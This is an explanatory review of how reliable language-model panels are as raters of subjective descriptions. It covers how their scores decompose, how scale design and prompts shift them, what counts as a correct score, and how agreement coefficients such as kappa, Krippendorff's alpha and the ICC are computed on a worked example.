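# The reliability of language-model panels as raters of subjective descriptions

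## What a panel of model raters is and what makes up its scores

A model rater is a language model that scores a text in answer to a researcher's question, using a numerical scale the researcher provides. Much of the literature calls it an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model). A panel is a group of model raters that score the same texts. Researchers usually average the scores or treat them as votes.

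Researchers use panels to rate qualities that have no answer key, such as the originality of a story or the strength of a feeling. The psychology study *Establishing the behavioral feasibility of a structured story-generation paradigm for neurophysiological research* used ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score stories from 1 to 5 for originality, coherence and elaboration, and averaged the two models' scores to reduce the bias of either one. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) needed to measure how emotional intensity changed as language models relayed a text through a chain of 100 steps.

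Suppose, then, that three models score four short descriptions of an emotional experience for intensity, from 1 (barely felt) to 7 (overwhelming). Each description is an item. One complete round of scoring, with fixed models, prompt and settings, is a pass. A single pass might produce these scores:

| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C | Panel mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: unease before a phone call | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.00 |
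| D2: numbness after bad news | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4.33 |
| D3: anger in an argument | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.33 |
| D4: panic in a crowd | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.33 |
| Model mean | 4.00 | 4.50 | 5.75 | 4.75 |

The models broadly agree on the order, from D1 at the bottom to D4 at the top, but they differ in how high their scores are. Model C gives the highest score in every row.

### The parts of a score

Each number in the table is a sum of five parts:

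*score = overall mean + item level + model severity + the model's view of that item + noise*

The overall mean is 4.75. An item's level is its distance from that mean, so D2, at 4.33, is 0.42 below it. A rater's severity is the distance of its average score from the overall mean, which is 1.00 above for model C, 0.25 below for model B and 0.75 below for model A. The term comes from educational measurement, where a more severe rater gives lower scores, so model C would be called lenient there. *Rating the Raters* (2026) follows that convention in a study of hate speech, where a more severe rater needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful.

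The first three parts predict that model C will give D2 a score of 4.75 − 0.42 + 1.00, or 5.33, but it gave a 6. The leftover 0.67 is the largest in the table. Model C may consistently treat numbness in this description as a strong emotion, which would be an effect specific to that model and item. Or the 6 may be noise, since language models usually pick their words partly by chance, and the same model might answer 5 if given the same prompt again.

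A single pass cannot show whether the leftover is view or noise, because the two are added together in the one number each cell holds. Anand (2026) makes this point in *Ask Which, Not How Good* about benchmarks that rely on model raters. With one run, the interaction between rater and material merges with the residual noise, so the design "cannot compute its own noise floor". Further passes separate the two. Scores of 6, 6 and 6 from model C on D2 would point to a view, while 6, 5 and 5 would indicate that at least part of the leftover was chance.

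A researcher with only one model is worse off. From Model A's scores alone (2, 3, 5, 6), they could not know that A scores low, or that it places D2 further down than the other models do. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same loss when a single model marks responses against a checklist under one prompt. Errors that the model repeats within a response merge with the differences between responses, and no statistic later computed from the resulting components can recover them. Psychometricians therefore split error by source, an approach called generalizability theory. Older test theory has a single undivided error term, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains.

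Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, fitted this five-part sum to 74.9 million ratings. Ten models with downloadable weights rated more than 100,000 single words on 14 dimensions, five times each. The models' shared level for each word accounted for 32.1% of the variation. Differences in how individual models rated particular words, apart from their overall severity, accounted for 16.9% on average, which leaves about half for severity and noise together. When Kriegmair and Wulff simulated ratings without these word-specific differences, the same analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variation to them, so the 16.9% is not an artefact of the method.

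That part was 4.8% for valence (how positive or negative a word is) and 22.6% for arousal (how excited or calm it makes the reader), the dimension nearest to emotional intensity. Some of the gap may come from the scales. The arousal prompt used a scale from 1 for excited to 9 for calm, and a model that gave high numbers to exciting words instead would have differed from the others on thousands of words for that reason alone.

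The sources of variation had different shares when models rated longer texts. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese exam essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences between essays accounted for 56.7% of the variation in scores, the models' overall severity for 16.7%, further differences in how models scored particular essays for 14.3%, and changes between repeats for 7.8%. Essay topics accounted for the small remainder. The average scores of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points, but all the models correlated similarly with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56).

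Those last two findings are compatible because a correlation ignores any constant that a rater adds to all its scores. If model C scored every item a full point lower, its correlations with A and B would not change. The constant does matter when a researcher uses the scores themselves, for example by counting every description with a score of 5 or more as intense. D3 and D4 would then count as intense under model A's scores, and D2 would also count under model C's.

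### Random error and bias, reliability and validity

Averaging shrinks random error, which changes from pass to pass and has no fixed direction, but it doesn't shrink bias, which repeats. Noise is random error in this sense, and a model's severity is bias, so ten more passes would estimate model C's extra point more precisely without removing it. Sunkavalli writes that in essay scoring, repeated calls to one model made "a biased number" more precise.

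A model's view of an item acts like a bias within that model, because it repeats on every pass. Across a panel whose members have unrelated views, it acts like random error, because one model's high score for numbness can offset another's low one. Averaging over passes therefore reduces only noise, while averaging over models can also reduce the effects of views and severity. With three models whose views are unrelated, views add a third as much variance to the panel mean as they would to a single model's score.

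This division fairly closely matches two older terms from measurement theory, reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from the measurement process. Validity is whether the scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) connect random error with reliability and systematic error with validity, and add that research on model raters has focused mostly on reliability.

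High reliability does not guarantee validity. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a thermometer stuck on one reading is perfectly consistent but useless. They tested seven models on judging whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, using two kinds of edit. One kind changed only the wording or register. The other made the claim broader or more confident, and human annotators confirmed the direction of the change. With cut-offs set to keep the models' verdicts suitably stable, the verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. The equivalent test for D1 would replace "uneasy" with "terrified" and check whether the score rises.

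Researchers usually validate model ratings of feelings by correlating them with human ratings. The ten models in Kriegmair and Wulff's study averaged moderate correlations, between 0.48 and 0.67, with published human ratings of the same words. Chehbouni and colleagues object that human ratings are an unreliable standard, because studies define the same quality differently and often give annotators vague instructions. Researchers also dispute whether a model's view of a subjective item can be an error at all. Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Council*, note that researchers increasingly regard differences between model raters as valid dissent. A panel mean treats these differences as error whether or not they are valid. If they are valid, the 4.33 for D2 hides a meaningful disagreement, since one model in three rates numbness as highly as anger.

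### Scoring one text or choosing between two

Each model scored one text at a time to produce the scores in the table. A researcher could instead show a model two descriptions and ask which is more intense. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both formats and their drawbacks. Single scores can miss small differences, and they may shift when the researcher changes the model. Paired comparisons become numerous as texts are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. Four descriptions make 6 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

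Having models choose between two texts removes the effect of severity, since model C's extra point applies to both. It can also reduce disagreement between models. Anand measured how reliably one model rater could separate competing AI systems if the supply of test questions were unlimited. When current models gave scores from 0 to 5, reliability levelled off between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the question set. When they chose between two answers, it reached about 0.99, although that figure comes from only 11 systems. Choosing also introduced a new bias, as the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer appeared first. A careful study therefore has to run every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

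A forced choice between two descriptions can also suggest a difference that hardly exists. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, took 29 tasks with two good answers each and had two OpenAI models compare each pair 50 times and score each answer separately 50 times. The average gap between the separate scores was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, on a 10-point scale. The models still picked winners, but on average 13.6% of their choices differed from the same model's majority choice for that pair. Yagubyan deliberately picked closely matched answers, so ordinary material should give steadier results. Model C scores both D2 and D3 at 6, but a forced choice between them would still produce a winner.

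Choices between descriptions also show only which is stronger, not how intense either one is. A panel can choose D4 in every pair that includes it whether the four descriptions are all mild or all extreme. A researcher who wants to know how intense an experience is needs scores or some outside reference point.

### Where panels came from

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 established the practice. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the studies' figures do not describe a current panel.

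Zheng and colleagues made single-model raters credible. They found that GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers matched human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another. They also compiled the first widely used list of model raters' faults. The models tended to favour the answer shown first and the longer answer. They possibly favoured their own text too, but there was too little data to be sure.

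Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed a panel as the remedy and called it PoLL ("Panel of LLm evaluators"). It consisted of three small models from different developers: Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. Each model scored alone, and the researchers combined the results by vote for right-or-wrong questions and by averaging for scores from 1 to 5. The panel's ranking of chatbots correlated at 0.917 with a public leaderboard based on human votes, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 alone, and the panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much. Much of the remaining evidence came from factual questions for which the raters were given the correct answer, and success on those is weak evidence that a panel can rate numbness or panic well.

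Zhao and colleagues designed the Language Model Council for tasks, such as emotional intelligence, that may be too subjective for a single model to judge fairly. Twenty models helped to write 100 dilemmas about conflicts between people, answered all of them, and then judged the answers. The resulting ranking agreed with human participants better than any individual model's ranking did. But the council compared answers in pairs, and it ranked the models that had written them. No member scored a description from 1 to 7, so the study supports present-day rating panels only indirectly.

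The hope was that one model's severity and views would offset another's, that no model's preference for its own text could decide a result with one vote among several, and that small models would keep the cost down. Apart from the lower cost, these benefits depend on the members making different errors. If models A, B and C had all learned from similar text to overrate numbness, the shared error would be part of D2's item level, and no calculation using the table could detect it. This danger is real, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent voters.

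## How a 1 to 7 scale turns a subjective description into a number

Suppose D2, the description of numbness after bad news, reads: "I put the phone down, sat at the kitchen table and didn't move for an hour. I couldn't feel anything." The prompt gives each model this text and asks it to rate the emotional intensity of the experience as a whole number from 1 (barely felt) to 7 (overwhelming). The models return 3, 4 and 6.

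Much of that spread can arise before a model picks a number. The prompt names a quality, but "emotional intensity" could mean how strongly the person feels, how hard the news hit them, or how vivid the writing is. Anchors, the words attached to points on the scale, help only a little because here they describe just the two ends and don't define a 4. Some models then write out their reasoning before they answer, while others give the digit immediately. The answer must be a whole number, so a model whose reasoning puts D2 between 3 and 4 loses that detail.

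Asking a model to reason in writing does not reliably bring its score closer to human scores. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotators on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets. The study tried step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and rephrased prompts. None of these consistently improved the match, though the models are now old.

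### What the anchors decide

A researcher can replace vague anchors with specific ones, and there is more than one way to do it:

| Point | Vague | Specific, about feeling | Specific, about disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | barely felt | the person notices almost no emotion | the person carries on as before |
| 4 | (no anchor) | the emotion is clear but shares the person's attention | the person carries on with difficulty |
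| 7 | overwhelming | the emotion fills the person's awareness | the person cannot act or speak |

The person in D2 feels nothing and doesn't move for an hour, so the description belongs near the bottom of the feeling scale and near the top of the disruption scale. Models would probably agree with each other more under either set of specific anchors than under the vague one. But the two sets measure different things, and higher agreement would not show which one the researcher meant by intensity.

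*Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a codebook, the written instructions and point descriptions that raters follow. The original codebook for the complexity of short stories described a 1 as "very simple with no elaborate elements" and a 5 as "highly complex and elaborate throughout". For one story that human raters had scored 2, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a 1 because the story lacked structure, while DeepSeek V3.1 gave a 3 because it counted the disjointed passages as a kind of complexity. A revised codebook told raters to list the story's characters, events and themes, then check whether these were developed and connected. This made clear that being disjointed does not make a story complex, which the original had left open, and both models then gave a 2.

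To write the revised codebooks, Zhang and colleagues had a reasoning model rate each text 16 times and kept the first chain of reasoning that ended in the human score. A language model condensed the kept reasoning into step-by-step instructions and fuller descriptions of each point on the scale. Four models from different developers then used the old and new codebooks on eight rating tasks. Average agreement among the four models, measured as an intraclass correlation (ICC), rose from 0.580 to 0.621 with codebooks based on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and to 0.607 with those based on gpt-oss-120b's. Like a correlation, this form of ICC ignores whether some models give consistently higher or lower scores than others.

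Agreement changed in opposite directions on the two story tasks, which those averages do not show. For complexity, agreement among the models rose from 0.613 to 0.700 or 0.771, depending on which model had supplied the reasoning. For engagement, it fell from 0.883 to 0.810 or 0.823, but the average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.303 to 0.380 or 0.391. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vague codebook had led the models into a shared bias, which the new one reduced. They did not test that explanation, but the result shows that a codebook can lower agreement within a panel while bringing its scores closer to human ones.

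### How many points the scale should have

A scale's range of numbers matters as well as its wording. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, chatbot answers and news summaries. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart. Li and colleagues calculated how reliable each group's average was and how closely the models' average matched the students', using a form of ICC that counts differences in severity.

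| Scale | Reliability of the student average | Reliability of the model average | Match between the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, although its lead over 0–100 was small. It led on only four of the six benchmarks, while 0–10 did best for chatbot answers and 0–100 for sentence similarity. Li and colleagues suggest that people and models adjust differently when the range changes, but they did not test why 0–5 did best.

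Their breakdown by gender suggests that the students were part of the cause. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six women barely changed (0.933 and 0.932) and agreement among the models rose slightly. The match between the models and the men fell from 0.839 to 0.751, while the match between the models and the women fell less, from 0.831 to 0.805. A few people who used the 0–10 scale inconsistently could account for much of its poor results.

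Li and colleagues did not test a 1–7 scale, and their result doesn't carry over to one. They tested the effect of the range of numbers and let raters use decimals on every scale. With one decimal place, a 0–5 scale has 51 possible scores, while a 1–7 scale of whole numbers has seven. Their study therefore doesn't show whether a researcher should use five or seven whole-number points.

A researcher also cannot safely convert scores from one scale to another by arithmetic, because a panel's 5 out of 7 may not be equivalent to its 71 out of 100. When Li and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, a model's toxicity scores agreed closely across the three scales, with an average ICC of 0.949. Agreement was weaker for chatbot answers, where the average was 0.740 and the weakest model's ICC was 0.479.

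### What item response theory adds

Averaging raw scores treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. Item response theory, a set of statistical models that testing researchers use to analyse exams, drops that assumption. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied one of these, the graded response model, to model raters. It gives each text a position θ on a continuous scale of quality and gives the rater a threshold *b* for each score. The chance that a text receives a score of *k* or higher is then

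*P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))*

where *a* is how sharply the rater separates texts on either side of a threshold. A text exactly at the threshold has an even chance of reaching that score.

A 1–7 scale has six thresholds, which need not be evenly spaced. Suppose model C has *a* = 2, with its threshold for a 6 at 0 and for a 7 at 1.5. If D2 lies at 0.2, it has a 60% chance of scoring 6 or higher and a 7% chance of scoring 7, so it scores exactly 6 about 53% of the time. Many other descriptions between 0 and 1.5 would also get a 6 from this model, including some much more intense than D2.

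Choi and colleagues used this approach to test seven models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with random sampling switched off. Each model rated the same material under four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The researchers then applied two criteria:

- Variation across prompts had to be below 0.1. For each version of the prompt, they measured how widely the estimated quality of texts varied within each score, and averaged this over the scores. They then divided the standard deviation of the four results by their mean.
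- Marginal reliability had to be above 0.7. This is the share of variation in the estimated qualities that comes from differences between texts and not from uncertainty in the estimates.

No model met both criteria for every quality. GPT-4o met them for the relevance, consistency and fluency of news summaries but not for coherence, where its variation across prompts was 0.29. When it rated how engaging chat replies were, it met the reliability criterion at 0.72, but its variation across prompts was 0.52. Harmless edits to the prompt therefore changed how precisely each score corresponded to a level of quality.

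The limit of 0.1 is a convention from fields such as analytical chemistry, so a value just above it is not a clear failure. The measure also does not detect a uniform shift in scores. If a typing error in a prompt led a model to score every text exactly one point higher, texts that had shared a score would still share one, and the variation across prompts would be zero. A researcher who plans to use the absolute scores should also compare the average score under each prompt.

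More detailed instructions usually reduced the variation. The variation in GPT-4o's ratings of the naturalness of chat replies fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when the model also reasoned step by step. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, however, adding step-by-step reasoning to the detailed prompt increased the variation on all five qualities.

Choi and colleagues had language models rate the naturalness, coherence and engagingness of chat replies on 3-, 5- and 7-point scales. Reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 with three points, 0.90 to 0.95 with five, and 0.81 to 0.97 with seven. Moving from five points to seven raised reliability in 13 of the 21 combinations of model and quality and lowered it in six, five of them for naturalness. Three points therefore look too few, while the choice between five and seven depends on the model and the quality being rated. But these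 figures measure how consistently one model ranks texts under near-identical prompts. The researchers did not compare the 5- and 7-point scores with human scores, and there is still no direct evidence on how well 1–7 ratings agree with them.

### Bunched scores, ceilings and halo

Unevenly spaced thresholds are one reason scores bunch on a few points. Choi and colleagues note that, given the same 5-point scale, one model may use every score while another effectively uses only three. A model with bunched scores has less influence on a panel's ranking because its scores hardly differ from item to item. Bunching also distorts the agreement coefficients described in the next section, and researchers have sometimes excluded raters that used two adjacent scores almost exclusively.

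A related fault is compression, in which a model scores weak texts too high and strong ones too low. In Sunkavalli's preregistered audit of essay scoring, the models scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human score on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that a generous rater overrated, so almost any second rater would score that group lower on average.

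Sunkavalli checked for the illusion with four sets of English essays that two trained people had each scored. He grouped the essays by the first person's scores and compared the models' scores with the second person's. Compression remained in two sets, was absent from a third and was reversed in the fourth. Where it occurs, subtracting a fixed amount from a model's scores cannot correct it, because the error depends on where the text lies on the scale.

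Ceilings cause a similar problem at the top of the scale, though there is little direct evidence of how often they affect model raters. In the example panel, subtracting model C's extra point turns its 6 for D3 and 7 for D4 into a 5 and a 6, which match the scores from models A and B. Suppose all three models give a 7 to a fifth description, of a parent who loses a child in a fire. The same correction lowers model C's score to 6, which wrongly suggests that it rated this description as less intense than the others did. Model C had already given a 7 to panic in a crowd, so it could not score the fifth description any higher. A lenient rater reaches the top of the scale sooner, and no later correction can recover the difference between descriptions that it scored 7.

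Models can differ in severity much more than trained people do. On the English essays, the two trained people's average scores differed by about 1% of the scale or less, while the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%. Severity can also change with the wording of the prompt. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring guides, the order of the models from harshest to most lenient stayed nearly the same for Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed more for English (0.56). A severity correction calculated under one prompt may therefore be wrong under another.

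Halo is a fault in which a model rating several qualities at once forms one overall impression that pulls all the scores in the same direction. If a prompt asks for the intensity, unpleasantness and vividness of D4, a strong impression of panic may raise all three. Correlated scores do not prove halo, since intense panic really is unpleasant. Sunkavalli therefore measured the correlation that remained between five essay scores after accounting for essay quality and model severity. It averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across individual models.

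It is unclear whether this halo is worse in models than in people. A first comparison suggested that the models showed at least as much halo as trained raters, but the models scored Portuguese essays and the people scored English ones. When both scored the same English essays, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two people. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved. Using a separate call for each quality, instead of one call per text, reduced median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 in six of the cheaper models, but it requires more calls.

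### Averaging over the model's probabilities

Researchers can recover some of the detail that a whole number loses. Before a language model produces a digit, it assigns a probability to every word or symbol that could come next. A researcher with access to these probabilities can take those for the digits 1 to 7, rescale them to add up to 1, and use them to calculate a weighted average. If model C gives D2 a 5 with probability 0.30, a 6 with 0.55 and a 7 with 0.15, the score is

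*5 × 0.30 + 6 × 0.55 + 7 × 0.15 = 5.85*

Two descriptions that would both get a 6 can now get different scores, which helps when ratings are bunched together. Choi and colleagues cite several studies that use the same probabilities to estimate how confident a model is in its rating.

Some commercial services do not release the probabilities needed for the weighted average. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the text often leads to one number, and nearly all the probability falls on that digit even when a second attempt would have produced another. In both cases, a researcher can instead run the prompt several times and count the answers. The weighted average also does not remove severity.

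An average can also hide the fact that a description has more than one plausible reading. If a model gives D2 a 2 with probability 0.5 and a 6 with probability 0.5, the weighted score is 4, which the model would never have returned. The two peaks suggest that its probabilities reflect two readings of the description, one about feeling and one about disruption.

### What counts as a correct score

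People can split in the same way. Suppose five of ten readers give D2 a 2 and the other five give it a 6. A panel that returns 4, 4 and 4 is right if the target is the mean human score, although no reader gave a 4. The same panel is badly wrong if the target is the distribution of human scores, because a good panel would then return a mixture of low and high scores. The target could also be the view of a particular group, such as people who have been bereaved. A researcher has to choose between these targets before calling any score an error.

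Most validation studies compare models with a single combined human score, but individual people often don't match that score closely either. In JUDGE-BENCH, one annotator's scores for how plausible a reply was in a telephone conversation had an estimated correlation of 0.80 with the combined human scores, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4o. For the qualities of replies in Topical Chat, a set of conversations about general topics, the figures were 0.56 and 0.26. Bavaresco and colleagues also found that every model matched people poorly on how engaging a text was. The human figure suggests how much agreement to expect, so a correlation of 0.5 could be good for one quality and poor for another.

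Some studies avoid the problem by leaving out disputed texts. Zhang and colleagues, who studied stories, summaries and translations, dropped any text whose human scores had a standard deviation above 1 and used the median score for each remaining text. The five 2s and five 6s for D2 have a standard deviation of about 2, so D2 would have been removed. The study's gains from better codebooks therefore apply to texts on which people roughly agreed.

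A single reader may also think that both 2 and 6 are reasonable scores for D2, depending on what intensity means, and choose one only because the form requires it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They compare the usual forced choice with a response set, in which the rater marks every score that could reasonably apply. Two readers who would both mark 2 and 6 agree completely, but under forced choice one may write 2 and the other 6. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot reveal the response sets unless the instructions cover every case in which more than one answer fits.

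This affects which models appear to be good raters. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, choosing a model by its forced-choice agreement with people led to results up to 31% worse than choosing it by response sets. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, Mistral Small ranked first by response sets on a toxicity task but seventh by forced choice. These results are partly simulated because the datasets held only forced choices from people. The researchers therefore assumed how often a person who chose one answer would also have accepted another. They tried a range of values based on how the models behaved, and forced choice became less dependable as the assumed overlap grew.

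Their first recommendation is to write instructions that settle the ambiguity, for example by telling raters whether numbness counts as a strong emotion or as the absence of one. If a researcher wants to keep both readings, they recommend collecting response sets. They found that about 100 items rated with both forced choice and response sets were enough to correct most of the error in existing forced-choice data. Their method covers any scale with separate points, so it would work for 1 to 7, although raters would have more options to consider than in a yes-or-no task.

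If the target is one group's view, the researcher has to collect scores from that group. In JUDGE-BENCH, all the models correlated better with non-expert annotators than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features of a text, and they warn that people and models can agree simply because they share a bias. A panel that predicts how the general public would score D2 could still predict a grief counsellor's score poorly.

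## Agreement across models: the coefficients and their thresholds

Inter-model agreement is how closely different models' scores match on the same items. Researchers report it with several coefficients, which can give very different results for the same ratings. In the example panel, model A scored the four descriptions 2, 3, 5 and 6, model B 3, 4, 5 and 6, and model C 4, 6, 6 and 7. Their agreement can look almost perfect or hardly better than chance, depending on the coefficient.

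### Counting matches

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs of scores that match. Three models give three pairs for each description, or 12 in all. Two pairs match exactly, both between models A and B, so exact agreement is 17%. Nine of the 12 differ by a point or less, so within-one agreement is 75%.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often raters would agree by chance. Two raters who picked whole numbers from 1 to 7 at random would match exactly 14% of the time and come within a point of each other 39% of the time. On a 1–5 scale, they would reach 20% and 52%. Chance agreement is higher still when scores are bunched together, since two raters who flipped a coin between 6 and 7 for every description would always be within one point. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that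 0% agreement is not a useful zero point, because raters who work independently almost never disagree on every item.

### Kappa and weighted kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects the exact agreement between two raters for chance:

*κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *p* is the share of items to which the two raters give the same score, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would match if each kept its own mix of scores but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is therefore the agreement beyond chance divided by its maximum possible value, as *Measurement in Health and Disease* explains. Models A and B match on half of the descriptions and would match on 19% by chance, so their kappa is 0.38. Models A and C never match, and their kappa is −0.14, even though both rate D1 lowest and D4 highest.

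Plain kappa suits categories better than a 1–7 scale, because it treats a 6 against a 7 as the same failure as a 1 against a 7. *Beyond kappa* (1999) credits Cohen with a weighted version for ordered scores, published in 1968. With the common choice of squared distances as weights, it is

*weighted κ = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)*

For models A and B, the observed weighted disagreement is 0.5 and the disagreement expected by chance is 4, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/4, or about 0.88. Weighted kappa is 0.44 for A and C and 0.56 for B and C, and the average over the three pairs is 0.63.

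Hayes and Krippendorff object to the way kappa defines chance. Kappa's baseline is each rater's own scoring habits, so a consistent difference between two raters also increases the disagreement expected by chance, which raises kappa. Model C scores 1.75 points higher than model A on average, and that gap accounts for almost half of the disagreement expected between them by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which the gap does not raise in this way, is 0.37 for the same pair, compared with a kappa of 0.44.

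### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

*α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ*

When every model has rated every item, the observed disagreement *Dₒ* is the average squared difference between two scores for the same item. The expected disagreement *Dₑ* is the average squared difference between any two scores in the table.

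The three pairs for D2 have squared differences of 1, 4 and 9. The squared differences for all four descriptions add up to 24, and dividing by the 12 pairs gives an observed disagreement of 2. The 12 scores in the table form 66 pairs, with an average squared difference of 4.77. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2/4.77, or 0.58.

Squaring the differences assumes an interval scale, on which every step is the same size. Krippendorff also defines an ordinal version, in which the distance between two scores depends on how many of the ratings lie between them, and a nominal version, in which all mismatches count equally. The example panel has an ordinal alpha of 0.57 and a nominal alpha of 0.04. In Krippendorff's worked example, with four raters and 12 items, alpha is 0.743 in the nominal version, 0.815 in the ordinal and 0.849 in the interval. The choice of version can therefore determine whether alpha meets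 the 0.80 threshold, so a reported alpha is incomplete unless the researcher names the version.

Alpha also works when ratings are missing. If one model refuses to rate a description, the other models' scores for it still count, as long as there are at least two.

### Kendall's W

Kendall's W measures agreement on order alone. Each of *m* models ranks the *n* items, with tied items sharing the average of their ranks, and the researcher adds up the ranks that each item received. If *S* is the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their mean, then

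*W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))*

Models A and B rank the descriptions 1, 2, 3 and 4. Model C gave D2 and D3 the same score, so its ranks are 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. The totals are 3, 6.5, 8.5 and 12, which makes *S* 42.5 and W 0.94, or 0.98 after a standard correction for the tie.

W is 1 when all the models produce the same order, and it averages 1/*m*, rather than 0, when their rankings are unrelated. That average is 0.33 for three models and 0.25 for four, so a W of 0.5 from a small panel indicates less agreement than an alpha of 0.5.

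### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) starts from an analysis of variance, which splits the variation in the scores by source. Each source has a mean square, which is a sum of squared distances divided by the number of independent values behind it. For the example panel, the mean squares are 6.083 for descriptions, 3.25 for models and 0.25 for the residual. The sum for descriptions uses the squared distance of each description's mean from the overall mean of 4.75, counted once for each of the three models. That sum is 18.25, and dividing it by 3 (one fewer than the number of descriptions) gives 6.083.

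The mean squares for items and models both include some of the leftover variation, which has to be subtracted to estimate the variances themselves:

- Items: *I* = (6.083 − 0.25) / 3 = 1.94
- Model severity: *M* = (3.25 − 0.25) / 4 = 0.75
- Leftover: *E* = 0.25

Each form of the ICC divides the item variance by the sum of the item variance and the variance that counts as error. The forms differ in whether they count differences in severity between models as error, and in whether they measure the reliability of one model's score or of the average over *k* models.

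| | One model | Average of *k* = 3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Severity ignored | ICC(3,1) = *I* / (*I* + *E*) = 0.89 | ICC(3,k) = *I* / (*I* + *E*/*k*) = 0.96 |
| Severity counted | ICC(2,1) = *I* / (*I* + *M* + *E*) = 0.66 | ICC(2,k) = *I* / (*I* + (*M* + *E*)/*k*) = 0.85 |

Li and colleagues call the two forms in the bottom row ICC(A,1) and ICC(A,k), where A stands for absolute agreement. They calculate each directly from the mean squares, which gives the same result.

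The coefficients in the top row measure whether the models place the descriptions in the same positions relative to one another. This requires slightly more than the same rank order, because a model that spreads its scores more widely than the others lowers ICC(3,1) even if it ranks every description the same way. The coefficients in the bottom row measure whether the scores themselves match.

*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating all three single-rater forms instead of choosing one in advance. The third, the one-way ICC, does not separate severity from the leftover variation, and here it is 0.63. Near-equal values would indicate no systematic differences between the raters. A consistency form well above the absolute form, such as 0.89 against 0.66, indicates that the raters do differ systematically, and the paper then regards the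 one-way form as invalid and misleading.

Krippendorff's alpha is closest to the one-way form of the intraclass correlation. Both treat the raters as interchangeable, so differences in severity between raters count as disagreement. The rest of the gap between 0.58 and 0.63 is due to the small number of items.

Cronbach's alpha, which equals ICC(3,k), is a different coefficient from Krippendorff's alpha. The example panel has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96 but a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58. Hayes and Krippendorff accept Cronbach's alpha as a measure of how reliable an average over raters is, but point out that it does not show how much the raters agree.

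Published studies often don't report which form of the ICC they used. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, reports that an ICC can be calculated in ten ways and that the choice has a large effect on the value. None of the reviewed studies that used an ICC specified which form.

### Where the thresholds come from

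Researchers usually compare a coefficient with a published threshold. The thresholds for Krippendorff's alpha come from his textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. He advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80.

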